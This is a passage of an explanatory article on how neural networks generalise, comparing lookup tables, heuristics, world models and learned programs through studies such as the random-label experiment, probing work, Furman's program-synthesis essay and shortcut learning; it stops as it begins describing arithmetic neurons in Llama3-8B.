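# Generalisation in neural networks and what it shows about the algorithms they learn

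## Generalisation, memorisation and what would count as a learned algorithm

In machine learning, generalisation means giving right answers on inputs that were not in the training examples. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and chatbots, often generalise well. For example, a network trained on a few million sums will usually give the right answer for two numbers that never appeared together in its training. It cannot have copied that answer from a stored example, and researchers disagree about what it does instead. Some think that training produces a general procedure, much like the one children learn for adding in columns. Others think it produces many narrow rules that together cover most cases, or a smooth fit to the data that involves no particular procedure. The answer matters in practice because two networks with the same score on familiar inputs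 can behave very differently on unfamiliar ones.

### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It works in layers, each of which multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a grid of weights, adds a few more parameters, and applies a simple function to every result, most often one that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that such a network is literally a curve fitter whose output is a surface made of many flat pieces joined at the edges. Training starts from random parameters, and an optimiser repeatedly changes them all a little in whatever direction lowers the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. Many training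 runs add weight decay, which keeps shrinking every parameter towards zero, so a weight stays large only if reducing the loss keeps moving it away from zero.

The transformer, the kind of network inside today's language models, works on a sequence of tokens, such as words, pieces of words or single digits. It turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position gather information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position. The last layer gives a score to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. He describes how these parts can divide up the work of addition, with attention lining up the matching digits,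 the feed-forward network adding each pair, and the carry being passed along as finished digits are fed back in.

### Two kinds of generalisation

Training examples come from a training distribution, which has its own typical lengths, contents and combinations. Held-out generalisation means giving right answers on new examples from the same distribution, and an ordinary test score measures this. Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of the subject, also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution. Its central quantity is the generalisation gap, the difference between the share of errors on the training sample and the probability of an error on a fresh random draw (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*). A small gap does not guarantee a similar error rate on inputs from a different distribution.

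Right answers on inputs of a kind the training distribution did not contain are out-of-distribution generalisation. The new inputs may simply be longer. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave leading language models of 2025 pairs of random numbers with anything from 1 to 100 digits, and found that every model that worked without running code lost accuracy as the numbers grew. Most already made a noticeable share of errors at twenty digits. (Nobody outside the companies can say how many twenty-digit sums those models trained on, but long sums are surely much rarer in text than short ones.)

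Test inputs may also combine familiar parts in new ways. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a chosen digit of a number when it is written in another base. They held back some pairings of number and base, and measured 99.83% accuracy on those. This is close to held-out generalisation, since the withheld pairings resembled the others. Withholding all the large numbers for certain bases would be a harsher test. The rules may also change between training and testing. For example, a network trained on decimal sums might be tested in base nine, where 5 + 6 is written 12. Someone who adds in columns only has to carry at nine instead of ten, whereas memorised decimal results are of little use.

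### The random-label experiment

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made generalisation look puzzling even in the held-out case. The researchers took standard image collections and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the valid labels. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "airplane", to use the example Zhang and colleagues gave when they republished the work in 2021. They then trained the same networks on the true and the random labels with the same settings. Because the random labels have no relation to the pictures, a network can lower its training loss on them only by memorising which label goes with which picture.

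CIFAR-10, the smaller collection, has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. These are the results for two versions of the Inception image network, with weight decay and similar aids switched off:

| Network and data | Labels | Right on training pictures | Right on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
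| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the networks fitted them almost as easily as the true labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. These networks scored no better than chance on new pictures. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training picture, and their errors on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels.

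It is not very surprising that the small Inception network could memorise the random labels, since fifty thousand random choices among ten labels contain about 166,000 bits of information and the network has 1,649,402 parameters. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each, which is roughly 102,000 weights for their CIFAR-10 images. It is more surprising that this excess capacity did so little harm when the labels were true. Classical guarantees of generalisation apply to classes of functions that are too limited to fit every possible labelling. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well a class can fit random labels, and if a class can fit all of them, the resulting bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

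Weight decay and similar methods cannot explain generalisation on their own either. They helped somewhat on ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 network reached 89.31% accuracy on new pictures with random cropping alone and 89.05% with weight decay added. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of ImageNet's random labels when trained with both weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units).

The network's size, architecture and optimiser were the same in the run that generalised and in the run that could not. The runs differed in their labels, and true labels follow regularities in the pictures. Those regularities do not fully explain the generalisation, because countless functions fit the 50,000 true labels perfectly and give nonsense everywhere else. Training must somehow favour functions that carry over to new pictures. A tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally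 well is called an inductive bias. The experiment shows that networks have a helpful inductive bias for natural images, but it does not describe that bias. It also does not show how the successful network computes its answers or how many of its training pictures it memorised.

### Tables, heuristics, algorithms and world models

A network might hold a lookup table, a bag of heuristics or an algorithm. A lookup table stores a separate answer for each input. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on some inputs and fails on the rest. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, which did well on pictures like those in its training data. It had learned the rule that a ruler in the photograph indicates cancer, which works as long as doctors mostly measure the lesions that worry them. A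 bag of heuristics is a large number of such rules whose outputs the network adds up, with no single procedure behind them. An algorithm is a short procedure, built from simple reusable steps, that gives the right answer on every input of a problem.

Even perfect behaviour does not show whether a network has memorised its answers or learned an algorithm, because the difference lies in how it works internally. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. An algorithm can also contain a lookup table. Column addition, for example, uses a table of the hundred sums of two single digits. Finding a table in a network is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless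 we also know how the rest of the network uses it.

A world model is an internal representation of the hidden state that produces the data, which the network uses for its predictions. Li and colleagues give this a formal version. Let W be the world and α the process of observation that turns a state of the world into an input. Cut the network at some layer, so that a first part f₁ turns the input into internal activations and a second part f₂ turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if there is a space M of simplified states, a map φ from the world to M and a map g from the activations to M, such that

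φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. W is the real living room, the input is a camera image, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan; the equation says that reading the activations with g gives the same position as measuring it in the room.

Both maps have to be simple, and g is usually linear, because otherwise g could compute M itself and any network would qualify. Li and colleagues add three further conditions. The model is *learned* if no equally simple map can read M from the raw input. Plain counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography and social relations, so finding such a picture inside a language model is weak evidence that training built it. The model is *emergent* if no equally simple map can read M from the output, as one could if the task were to report M. The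 model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it.

The equation only has to hold approximately. The definition covers the state of the world, not how a network updates that state or acts on it, so a network can have a world model without having an algorithm for its task. Li and colleagues expect many networks to combine a partial world model with various heuristics, and cite a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello as a likely example.

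### Probes and interventions

Researchers find such representations with probes and interventions. A probe, the g of the definition, is a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. If it succeeds on fresh examples, the activations contain the quantity in an accessible form. A probe does not show whether the rest of the network uses the quantity, so researchers also intervene by changing the activations and observing how the output changes. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had one neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones.

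Darade and Thorat found a case in which the two tools support different conclusions. Their transformers had to report a digit that can be calculated exactly by dividing the number N by the base B raised to the position D, dropping the fraction, and taking the remainder on division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The formula suggests a sequence of steps, and linear probes at the token for D recovered the results of two of them, B^D perfectly and the quotient N/B^D almost perfectly (an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). A linear fit to the raw inputs reached only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for N/B^D. One reason for caution is that probes could also recover much of this information from the networks before any training.

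The intervention replaced the information that the output positions receive from that token with information from another problem, the donor. If the quotient travelled along this route, a donor with a different N should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did one with a different B. When the donor had a different D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was present at that token, but the output used only the position from it.

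Darade and Thorat then looked for the circuit, meaning a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. About 20% of the candidate attention connections were enough for 93.40% accuracy, and in this circuit information about N, B and D stayed mostly separate until the output. The output positions might still carry out something like the division, but the experiment rules out the particular staged algorithm that the probes had made plausible. An investigator who used only probes would probably have reported that algorithm as found.

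### The counting argument

We can sometimes rule out a full lookup table without examining a network's internals, by counting the bits the table would need. Two integers between 0 and 9,999,999,999 can each take 10¹⁰ values, which makes 10²⁰ pairs. Their sum can take about 2 × 10¹⁰ values, so storing it requires about 34 bits, and the full table would need about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a transformer can store by training hundreds of them on random strings, which, like random labels, offer nothing to generalise. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with a trillion parameters could store roughly 10¹¹ sums, or one pair in a billion. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in the same kind of experiment on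 its own small transformers. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. In their tests, with up to 49,920 random facts, the width a transformer needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

Even so, a lookup table of all the sums would not fit in the network. However the network uses them, a trillion parameters at 16 bits each hold at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough for about one pair in two hundred million. A network that covered more pairs by exploiting regularities among the sums would not be storing each answer separately, so it would not be a lookup table.

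Some transformers that can add are too small to store the sums they are tested on. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained one with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 of AdderBoard's test sums right, after the late jump in accuracy known as grokking. At 32 bits each, 57 parameters could store only 53 sums. Transformers whose weights are set by design can be even smaller. Papailiopoulos lists one with ten parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports one with five, which an AI agent devised in eight minutes. These counts slightly understate what the networks use, because fixed codes for the position of each digit provide part of the solution but do not count as parameters.

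The argument rules out only a separate entry for each pair. Many solutions lie between that and one procedure for all pairs, and some are very good. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) observes that five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, but analyses each digit of the answer as depending on just three pairs of digits, those in its own column and in the two columns to its right. A network that computed every digit this way would be wrong whenever a carry had to travel further, through two columns that each add up to nine. This is uncommon, so the three-column rule gets the whole sum right for about 96% of random pairs of ten-digit numbers.

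A rule that uses six columns gets about two sums in 100,000 wrong. It would pass a test of 10,000 random sums without a mistake four times out of five, but it would still get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. By the definitions above it is a heuristic, though an ordinary test would usually fail to distinguish it from the algorithm. AdderBoard supplements its random sums with ten hand-picked edge cases, including the longest possible carries. These catch this rule, but a network with less obvious gaps might still pass. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) describes transformers trained to distinguish correct binary sums from sums with one wrong bit. They pass their checks without error but fail on a small set of other cases.

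A large network can hold many such rules, each covering gaps left by others, so we cannot tell from the number of possible inputs whether it has learned many rules or a single procedure. There are three competing views of what training produces. The program view is that training finds something like a compact program for the task, and that networks generalise because such programs do. Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) argues for this view. The heuristics view is that networks generalise by combining many narrow rules that together cover a wide range of inputs but not all of them. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) leans towards this view for language models. The simplicity view is that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data, and that this tendency explains generalisation whatever the computation inside the network looks like.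 Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this view as a prominent answer and criticise it.

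## The view that networks generalise because they learn programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, Furman proposes that training a neural network amounts to searching for a short program that explains the data. A short program that fits the training examples has probably captured the rules that produced them. The same rules produce new cases, so the network gets those right too. Furman describes the idea as common among researchers at the leading AI companies but not popular in machine learning at large.

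Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. For example, a logic gate takes two or three bits, and each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one cell of its tape. The limit on inputs matters because a single piece that took in the whole input could be a lookup table. Any network is trivially a program, since a computer can run it, but the claim is that training creates a more specific program inside the network, much as an engineer turns an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components, into one particular circuit.

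### Solomonoff induction

The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string (or computes a given function) on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a low complexity because one line of code prints it, whereas the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list of results itself.

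A Solomonoff learner starts with every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). To predict what comes next, it discards the programs that contradict the data and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. If two programs fit equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight. On any sequence, whatever its source, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on that predictor's complexity.

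No computer can carry out this method. To know which programs fit the data, the learner would have to know which of them ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this. A time limit on each program makes the search possible but far too slow, because the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, a length equal to only about a dozen characters of code. Furman hypothesises that training by gradient descent (the small downhill changes to the weights described earlier) finds similar programs with far less computation.

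This view can explain the random-label experiment. A fairly short program can produce the true labels, using rules such as "cats have pointed ears and whiskers", and a bias towards short programs leads training to find it. No program much shorter than the list of labels can produce random labels, so the same network ends up storing the list. But a preference for simple functions would explain the result equally well, regardless of how the network computes them, so evidence from inside networks is needed to show that they learn programs in particular.

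### Circuits in an image classifier

Apart from a small transformer that learned a trigonometric algorithm for modular addition, the essay's main direct evidence comes from InceptionV1, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Olah and colleagues (2020) studied which images activate each neuron most strongly, then which weights connect neurons in one layer to those in the next. As Furman recounts, neurons in the first layers respond to edges at particular angles, textures and changes of colour. Later neurons respond to curves and corners, and still deeper ones to eyes, wheels and windows.

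The weights show how the network builds later detectors from earlier ones. A neuron for dog heads gets input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A neuron for cars gets input from neurons that detect wheels, windows and car bodies in the positions they have in a car. The network also reuses earlier detectors, so the same edge detectors help it detect wheels, faces and buildings.

A lookup table has nothing like this structure, but it is less clear that the finding counts against the heuristics view. A neuron that adds up evidence from wheels, windows and bodywork is using a heuristic, and it will presumably fail on a car up to its doors in snow. InceptionV1 seems to contain heuristics that are layered and shared. This is more orderly than a set of independent heuristics but still falls short of a procedure that is always right, though there may be no such procedure for recognising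 cars.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a case that looks more like a sequence of steps. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues traced its activations and found an intermediate representation of Texas.

Furman accepts that clean results are rare. In real language models, the available tools usually explain only a small part of the network, and less convincingly than in the clean cases. If networks in general learn programs, why do researchers mostly find a mess, with single neurons that respond to several unrelated things? Furman answers with a thought experiment adapted from Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). Neuroscientists study the MOS 6502, a chip that runs Atari games, by recording the voltages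 of single transistors and destroying transistors to see what happens to the games. They fail to understand the chip because subroutines and variables do not correspond to single transistors, and one transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. Yet the chip certainly runs programs. A network might likewise run a program whose parts do not correspond to single neurons.

The analogy does show that a mess at the level of neurons is weak evidence against a program. But it is not evidence for one, because we know from the chip's designers that the chip runs programs, and nobody designed the computation in a trained network. If finding clean circuits raises our confidence that networks learn programs, then failing to find them must lower it, by an amount that depends on how good the tools are. Anyone who counts the clean cases in favour and uses the analogy to excuse all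 the messy ones has made it impossible for inspection to count against the view. Furman half concedes this in a footnote, observing that we can reasonably draw conclusions about someone who comes to court without evidence.

The microprocessor reply would make the view unfalsifiable if inspection were the only test. Researchers could limit how much the reply can explain away by installing known programs in networks and measuring how often their tools recover them. They can also test the view without inspecting the network, because a short program and a large collection of rules should fail on different inputs. Furman turns to indirect arguments, beginning with the number of parameters a network needs.

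### The argument from approximation

According to a classical theorem, a network with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output) can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, given enough units. The difficulty is how many units are enough. For functions of d variables with r bounded derivatives, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that the number of parameters n must satisfy

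n ≳ ε^(−d/r)

where ε is the largest error we allow and ≳ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. Take ε = 0.1, r = 1 and d = 10, which describes a function of ten inputs with a limited slope. The bound comes to 10¹⁰ parameters. We can see why by laying a grid over the inputs. The function may change by about 0.1 over a distance of 0.1, so we need a separate value at ten points along each of ten axes, which makes 10¹⁰ points. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million inputs, and for these the formula gives a 1 followed by a million zeros.

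The bound assumes that the parameters vary continuously with the function they approximate. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) showed that without this assumption the provable minimum drops to about ε^(−d/2r), or 10⁵ in the example. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) then showed that extremely deep and narrow networks can achieve this minimum for r = 1. The requirement still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and at twenty inputs it is back to 10¹⁰.

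Real networks manage with far fewer parameters, so the functions they learn cannot be arbitrary. They must have some special structure, and Furman's candidate is composition. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, worked out the saving for functions that form a tree of two-input pieces, such as this one with eight inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

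A tree with d inputs has d − 1 pieces. Each piece is a function of two variables and costs about ε^(−2/r) units, so a deep network laid out like the tree needs about (d − 1)·ε^(−2/r) units altogether. With the same numbers as before, that is 9 × 100 = 900 in place of 10¹⁰. With twenty inputs it is 1,900 in place of 10²⁰. (These figures again leave out constant factors, and Poggio and colleagues count units where the earlier bound counts parameters.)

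Danhofer and colleagues extend the argument to every function that a computer can evaluate in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. They prove that any such function breaks down into polynomially many pieces, each with a small fixed number of inputs, by translating the computation into a circuit of logic gates. A deep network of manageable size can therefore represent any efficient program.

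This result is almost too general to support the program view. A computer can also efficiently evaluate a bag of a million heuristics, so by the same theorem the bag is a composition of pieces that each take few inputs. The two views differ on how short the program is and how much it reuses its parts, and the theorem doesn't resolve either question.

Composition is also only one way to avoid the exponential. Smoothness is another. For a ten-input function with ten bounded derivatives, the original formula gives ε^(−1), or 10 parameters at ε = 0.1, though the constant it leaves out may be large. Danhofer and colleagues discuss two more ways. The data may lie near a surface of few dimensions within the space of possible inputs, or the answer may depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. They doubt that the first is enough alone, because real data often lack the geometry that the theory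 assumes. Still, a smooth fit along such a surface would need few parameters and would involve hardly any program.

### The argument from depth

Furman singles out composition because of a group of theorems about depth. A function that consists of many steps should be hard for a network with few layers to compute, because each layer can only work on the results of the layers before it. The standard example uses the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Applying it twice gives two tents side by side, and each further application doubles their number, so L applications give a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) teeth.

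A deep network can compute the sawtooth with few units because it reuses the same small module many times, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. With L layers of three units each, it can produce all 2^L − 1 of the sawtooth's bends. A network with one hidden layer needs at least one unit per bend, because each unit adds at most one bend to the graph. For L = 20, the deep network needs 60 units and the shallow one needs 1,048,575.

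Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that shallow networks can fail even to approximate what a deep network computes. For every whole number k, there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to an average error below 1/64. The proof counts the oscillations in a network's output, which extra layers can multiply but extra units only add to. Eldan and Shamir found a similar gap between one and two hidden layers for functions of many variables. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) surveys this and similar results. Eldan and Shamir's functions depend only on the distance from a centre, so they too have a natural first step, which is to compute that distance. Furman takes the pattern as a sign that depth helps with problems that have to be solved step by step.

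However, a network that can represent a function may still be unable to learn it. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent cannot learn Telgarsky's sawtooth, even in a deep network that could represent it exactly. They showed that, under some technical conditions, gradient descent makes no useful progress on a function unless some three-layer network can do slightly better on it than a trivial guess. Roughly speaking, gradient descent needs at least a weak signal in its first steps, and a very rapidly oscillating function provides none.

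This is a serious problem for the argument from depth, because its textbook example is a function that training fails to learn. However, *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that training can learn one function that a deep network approximates well and a shallow one badly. The size of the advantage also depends on how we measure networks. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm of the weights instead of the number of neurons. By that measure, the sawtooth requires an exponentially large norm at every depth, and extra layers bring little or no benefit.

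### Do different networks find the same solution?

Training specifies a task but not a method, yet networks with different random starting points often reach similar solutions. According to Furman, separate training runs of one architecture produce similar representations. A simple linear map can often translate the activations of a transformer into those of a convolutional network, an image network of quite different design, if both have learned the same task. The early layers of vision networks even contain filters that resemble the responses of cells in the primate visual cortex. Furman suggests that a task has only a few really good programs and that different searches find them.

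One of the essay's examples, CLIP, is weak evidence because OpenAI trained the model to represent a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" by similar lists of numbers. The other examples do suggest that the data strongly shape the solution. But this is also true of principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, which gives essentially the same result every time and involves nothing we would call a learned program. Similar representations show that two networks keep similar information in a similar layout, but the networks might still do different things with it. Darade and Thorat's transformers held a quotient that they did not use to produce their outputs. Furman also allows that some of the convergence may come from the optimiser and not from the problem.

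*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the belief that representations improve as networks grow. It hypothesises that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A fractured representation splits what should be one piece of knowledge into several disconnected, redundant pieces. In an entangled one, functions that should be independent interfere with each other. A well-written addition program uses the same carrying routine for every column, whereas a fractured network would have several partial versions, and correcting one would not correct the others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that such flaws are largely invisible on data like the training data, because two networks can give identical outputs on that data and still respond differently to an intervention.

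Networks could converge and still be fractured, since two networks might fracture in similar ways and a linear map between them would not reveal the fracture. But if fracture is common, "short program" is a poor description of what training produces, even if the networks are very similar.

### What the program is, and how training could find it

Furman admits two large gaps in the theory. The first is that nobody has defined what a program is inside a network. Parameters are continuous, but programs are discrete, and changing one operation can change everything a program does. Suppose that one setting of the weights clearly implements program A, and another implements program B, which lacks one of A's subroutines. We can move from the first setting to the second in tiny steps that change the network's behaviour smoothly, and the subroutine does not disappear at any particular point. We also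 cannot define the program as the function the network computes, since a lookup table may compute the same function.

Furman looks for a solution in degeneracies, which are changes to the weights that don't change the network's output. For example, if a neuron never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value, and the network behaves like a smaller one without that neuron. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that draws on algebraic geometry, studies how degeneracies affect learning. It might eventually provide a precise definition of the size of the program in a network, but this is still a research plan.

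The view also leaves unclear how gradient descent could find short programs. Gradient descent uses only the effect of small changes to the current weights on the loss, and the loss does not measure program length. Furman guesses that simple programs lie on paths of decreasing loss towards more complex ones, so training builds a program in stages without searching the whole space of programs.

In the discussion below the essay, one reader made the good objection that all networks of a given architecture are equally long as programs (the number of parameters times the bits in each), so training cannot be choosing short ones, and the essay must be about simple functions instead. Furman replied that an "effective program" stands between the parameters and the function. It matters because two settings of the weights that compute the same function can develop differently under further training.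 That seems right, but it relies on the undefined notion described in the first gap.

A bigger difficulty is that training fails to find some short programs. In a parity task, the network receives n bits and must output whether the number of ones among a particular k of them is odd. The program is one line of code, but a commenter notes that gradient training needs on the order of n^k steps, which for 10 bits out of 100 is 10²⁰. Cryptographers' pseudorandom functions also have short code, and no efficient method can learn them from examples unless the cryptography is broken. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem with a similar result for small logic circuits. A Solomonoff learner would find all of these programs from modest amounts of data.

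Furman agrees that training differs from the ideal here, so at most it favours only those short programs that it can assemble in stages, with each stage improving the predictions. The same commenter recalled an experiment in which networks had to give the parity of several simple judgements about images. The networks stopped learning at about four judgements, but managed up to twenty when the training data also included the answer to each judgement.

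Other readers questioned whether the preference is universal. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and any one function has a short program in a suitably chosen language. Changing the language alters all complexities by at most a constant number of bits, but with little data that constant can determine which function is preferred. One reader added that architecture and training on altered copies of the training examples both affect generalisation, which is hard to explain if every network has the same general preference for simplicity.

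A reader with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory had the opposite complaint, and asked what networks could be doing other than learning programs. This reader expected networks to be about as modular as living things, with many odd couplings and fragile spots, and to find solutions that are fairly simple but not the simplest. Many defenders of the heuristics view could accept that description. They would disagree with the program view only if it claimed that the learned program is short and reuses its parts.

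### Predictions for new lengths, changed rules and scale

Composition alone does not predict how a network will handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so one that adds ten-digit numbers cannot take an eleventh digit. Furman noted in reply to a commenter that a procedure for all lengths corresponds to a family of circuits with a common rule for building them. The prediction that networks will generalise to longer inputs comes from the assumption that they learn short programs, because the shortest program for sums of up to ten digits is probably a loop that also works for eleven. A network with a fixed number of layers can repeat a loop only a limited number of times before it gives an output. The view should therefore predict that accuracy holds well past the training lengths and then fails at a limit set by depth or numerical precision.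 If accuracy starts to fall as soon as inputs exceed the training lengths, that is evidence against the view.

A network that has learned a program should need only a small change when the rules of its task change. A network trained on decimal sums cannot be expected to add in base nine unless something indicates the new base, so the useful measure is how many new examples it needs to adapt. If the base appears in one place in the learned program, a few examples should be enough to change it, and the correction should apply to every column. A network with separate rules for different digits would have to relearn them one at a time.

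Furman expects larger networks to find simpler solutions. More parameters make room for longer programs, including ones that memorise, but with a strong bias towards short programs, the extra room should mostly make good short programs easier to reach. Furman sees no reason in principle for a ceiling. One commenter objected that better accuracy has so far required exponentially more computing power, which we would also expect if larger networks mainly added rules for rarer and rarer cases. The gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is more informative than overall accuracy. If larger networks settle on a single procedure, the gap should close as they grow. If they mainly collect more rules, they should keep improving on common cases but still make errors on combinations that were rare or absent in the training data.

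## The view that networks generalise by combining many narrow rules

According to the heuristics view, a network gets most new questions right because many of its narrow rules apply to any ordinary question, and the rules that favour the right answer outweigh the others. No part of the network has to represent the whole task. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell leans towards this view in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends a harsher version.

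### Shortcut learning

The view extends older findings about shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training distribution for reasons unrelated to the task. The ruler in the skin-lesion photographs is one example, and *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes two more. The first, studied in 2019, was a language network that judged whether one sentence implies another. It did very well on the standard test, but it relied on superficial cues such as how many words the sentences shared. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" share all their words, but neither implies the other. On sentences where such cues did not help, the network did far worse. The second network had learned the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. When researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels, a change that would hardly affect a human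 player, the network's performance fell sharply.

Ordinary tests missed these shortcuts because the test examples contained the same regularities as the training examples. Today's language models are much less brittle, as Mitchell accepts, but they may still rely on the same kind of rules, just many more of them.

### Why many partial rules could be enough

Combining many weak rules can give reliable answers. Suppose 101 rules each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority answer is then right about 98% of the time. But rules learned from the same data will not have independent errors on an unfamiliar kind of input. Many may depend on a regularity that no longer holds, and those rules will fail together. So the view can explain why a network is reliable on familiar inputs and why it sometimes fails badly after a small change in its inputs.

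Training is also easy on this view, because each rule lowers the loss a little by itself and gradient descent can add rules one at a time. This fits the difficulty of learning the parity task from the last section. No rule that looks at fewer than all k relevant bits predicts the answer better than chance, so training has no partial rule to start from. Furman's amended version of the program view also predicts this difficulty, so parity does not decide between the two views.

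Although heuristics work well, Mitchell thinks that people also use abstract models, and guesses that our limits push us towards them. We have little working memory, we think slowly, and our surroundings keep changing, so we cannot rely on an enormous number of specific rules the way a network with billions of parameters can.

### Illegal moves in chess

Marcus argues in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) that language models lack proper world models. He uses "world model" to mean a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things, such as the board that an ordinary chess program updates after every move. Language models have read the rules of chess and presumably millions of games. They can play the opening decently by continuing familiar sequences, since White has only twenty possible first moves and only a handful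 are common. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and according to Marcus the models then play worse and start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, yet in a game it moved a queen over one. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of 2025, to make an illegal move in four moves in one game and six in another.

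After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus wrote that the criticism still applied. The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, July 2026) reported that the leading models still sometimes played illegal moves.

We would expect these failures from rules that cover common positions and leave gaps elsewhere. But an illegal move doesn't show that a model has no record of the board, because the record may be unreliable or the model may have failed to use it. Marcus concedes one apparent exception, a network trained on the board game Othello, though according to a later study this network may also track the board with many local heuristics. To find out whether a network lacks a general procedure, we have to look inside it, and researchers have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic.

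### The arithmetic neurons of Llama3-8B

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their main results are for Llama3-8B, which reads each number from 0 to 999 as a single token. They gave it short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", and kept only those it answered correctly.

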